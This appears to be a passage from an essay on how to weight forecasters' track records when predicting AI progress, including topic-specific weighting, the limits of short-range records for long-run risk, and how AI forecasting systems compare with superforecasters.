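A record of six-month forecasts fits both explanations equally well. Amodei said in March 2025 that Nobel-level AI was two to four years away. That range widens to 2027–2037 under the first explanation and to 2027–2030 under the second.

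A factor based on recent forecasts is also likely to be too small for long ones, because if a five-year forecast made in 2024 takes fifteen years to come true, its full error won't be known until 2039.

The bias can also change. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Adding the 2025 delay to the forecasters' December dates would have corrected the same error twice and moved the forecast even further from the current one. Company heads might start giving later dates if everyone began tripling their predicted timelines.

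### Weighting by topic

Musk's predictions were much too early for cars and much closer for AI models, which suggests weighting his predictions about physical machines and software separately. The 2022 tournament supports this approach, because the experts beat the superforecasters on AI but lost to them on climate technology. Their overall scores were nearly equal, so a single weight for each group would have hidden both differences.

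Which forecasters come out ahead depends partly on how the topics are defined. The tournament's results favour the experts on AI, but neither group has a clear lead on new technology, a category that includes hydrogen and carbon capture. A grader who chooses the categories after seeing the results can usually find one in which a favourite forecaster did well.

Narrow topics also leave few questions in each one. A common solution is to combine a person's record on the topic with their record overall, giving the topic record a weight of:

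w = n ÷ (n + k)

The weight is n/(n + k), where n is the number of questions on the topic and k is the variance of scores between questions divided by the variance of true skill between topics. With the spread of 0.3 from the earlier example, and assuming that a person's true skill varies by about 0.05 between topics, k is 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or 36. Four questions on a topic then get a weight of 10 percent, 36 get 50 percent and 144 get 80 percent. Related questions should count for less, so the four AI questions in the tournament, treated as 1.2 questions, would get only about 3 percent.

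That is a good argument against large adjustments, but it assumes that nothing else is known about the topic. If a forecaster only extends trends, we have reason to expect better forecasts of benchmark scores than of elections, even before any forecasts have been scored. The available records support larger adjustments on some topics than on others.

| Topic | Record available | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
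| Benchmarks | Many scored forecasts, mostly since 2021 and mostly about language models | Some extra weight for people who expected fast progress, while the trend lasts |
| Revenue | A few yearly figures for the same few companies | Raise cautious forecasts somewhat |
| Physical machines | Many forecasts about cars, a large share of them Musk's | A long delay for Musk, less certain for others |
| Jobs | A few forecasts, mostly correct when they expected little change | Little reason to prefer anyone |
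| Catastrophe | No resolved forecasts | No performance weights |

Progress in one area can also affect another. Better AI models may help engineers build better robots, which would make the record of self-driving car forecasts from the 2010s a poor guide to the 2030s. Doubts that AI would replace jobs have held up so far, but they have faced few hard tests because companies had few programs that could do whole jobs before 2026.

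### From short questions to long ones

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the problem with forecasting existential risk as slow feedback and "elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) makes the related point that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

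Years without an AI catastrophe would do little to settle the argument about the risk of one. After their eight-week debate in 2023, the concerned participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. If the concerned group's risk is spread evenly over the years, it comes to about 0.29 percent a year. Five years without a catastrophe would then favour the sceptics by 1.015 to 1, and twenty years by 1.06 to 1. Even if the concerned group placed all of its 20 percent in the first ten years, ten years without a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.

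A forecaster's record on short-range questions does show some general habits. Someone whose "90 percent" predictions about next year come true half the time is unlikely to be well calibrated about 2050, and among Tetlock's experts, skill on short-range questions carried over to longer-range ones. This is a reason to ignore forecasters who have done very badly, but it gives little reason to prefer one forecaster who has done well over another.

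A short record is more useful when the long forecast depends on quantities that can be measured along the way. Crox could find and correct the error in Cotra's forecast because Cotra had written down each growth rate. The forecast would deserve less weight if she had given only the date. Yudkowsky's claim that superhuman AI will kill everyone has no such intermediate figures to check.

When more questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views from everyone else about long-term risks. Even then, the track record will cover only eight of the 78 years between the tournament and 2100.

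### AI systems as forecasters

Asking an AI for forecasts is now an alternative to choosing among committed people. In 2025 the best language model still trailed superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters.

By July 2026 the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning to produce the final probability.

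Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the company's objection that the human scores date from 2024. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026) raised a different problem, that a program can look skilled on ForecastBench by staying close to the market price. About half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the forecasters receive the current price. By August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it. The superforecasters did not clearly beat it either, so the objection also weakens the test as a measure of their skill.

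The Metaculus tournaments are harder to dismiss, because bots and professionals answer the same new questions without seeing one another's forecasts. The bots trailed the professionals by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. Wilson reports that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from zero, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the spring, the bots had done worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, but Metaculus had only 21 continuous numerical questions to compare.

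These programs could ease several of the problems above. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecast about 2040 that took five minutes and cost $8. A program can answer hundreds of questions in the time a person takes to answer a few, so its record can soon reach 144 questions. De Neufville found that one program had read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, which few human forecasters could do.

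However, forecasts from many AI programs may not be independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text and often build forecasting programs on the same few models. When six AI systems predicted the results of a football tournament, they agreed with one another far more often than they were right, so a majority vote did not improve on their individual predictions.

Their skill is also unproven on the questions that matter most here, including conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before Alexander's article, AI systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he interviewed thought the systems had not fully understood what the condition meant, and expected them to improve gradually.

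A causal forecast is harder still. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so an accurate conditional forecast could link its victory to a recession it did not cause. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs a causal forecast. To study causal forecasting, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the outcomes.

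The programs have been weak at predicting AI progress too. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. The programs' instructions may be part of the reason. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly, an assumption that has worked badly for AI benchmarks.

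Removing that sentence would be easy, but finding out whether the removal helps would take years. Researchers can't ask a current model to forecast the progress of 2023, because it has probably read about what happened. Some experts told Alexander that they were not sure there was a problem. They have a point, because many related misses in one fast year may amount to little more than one surprise.
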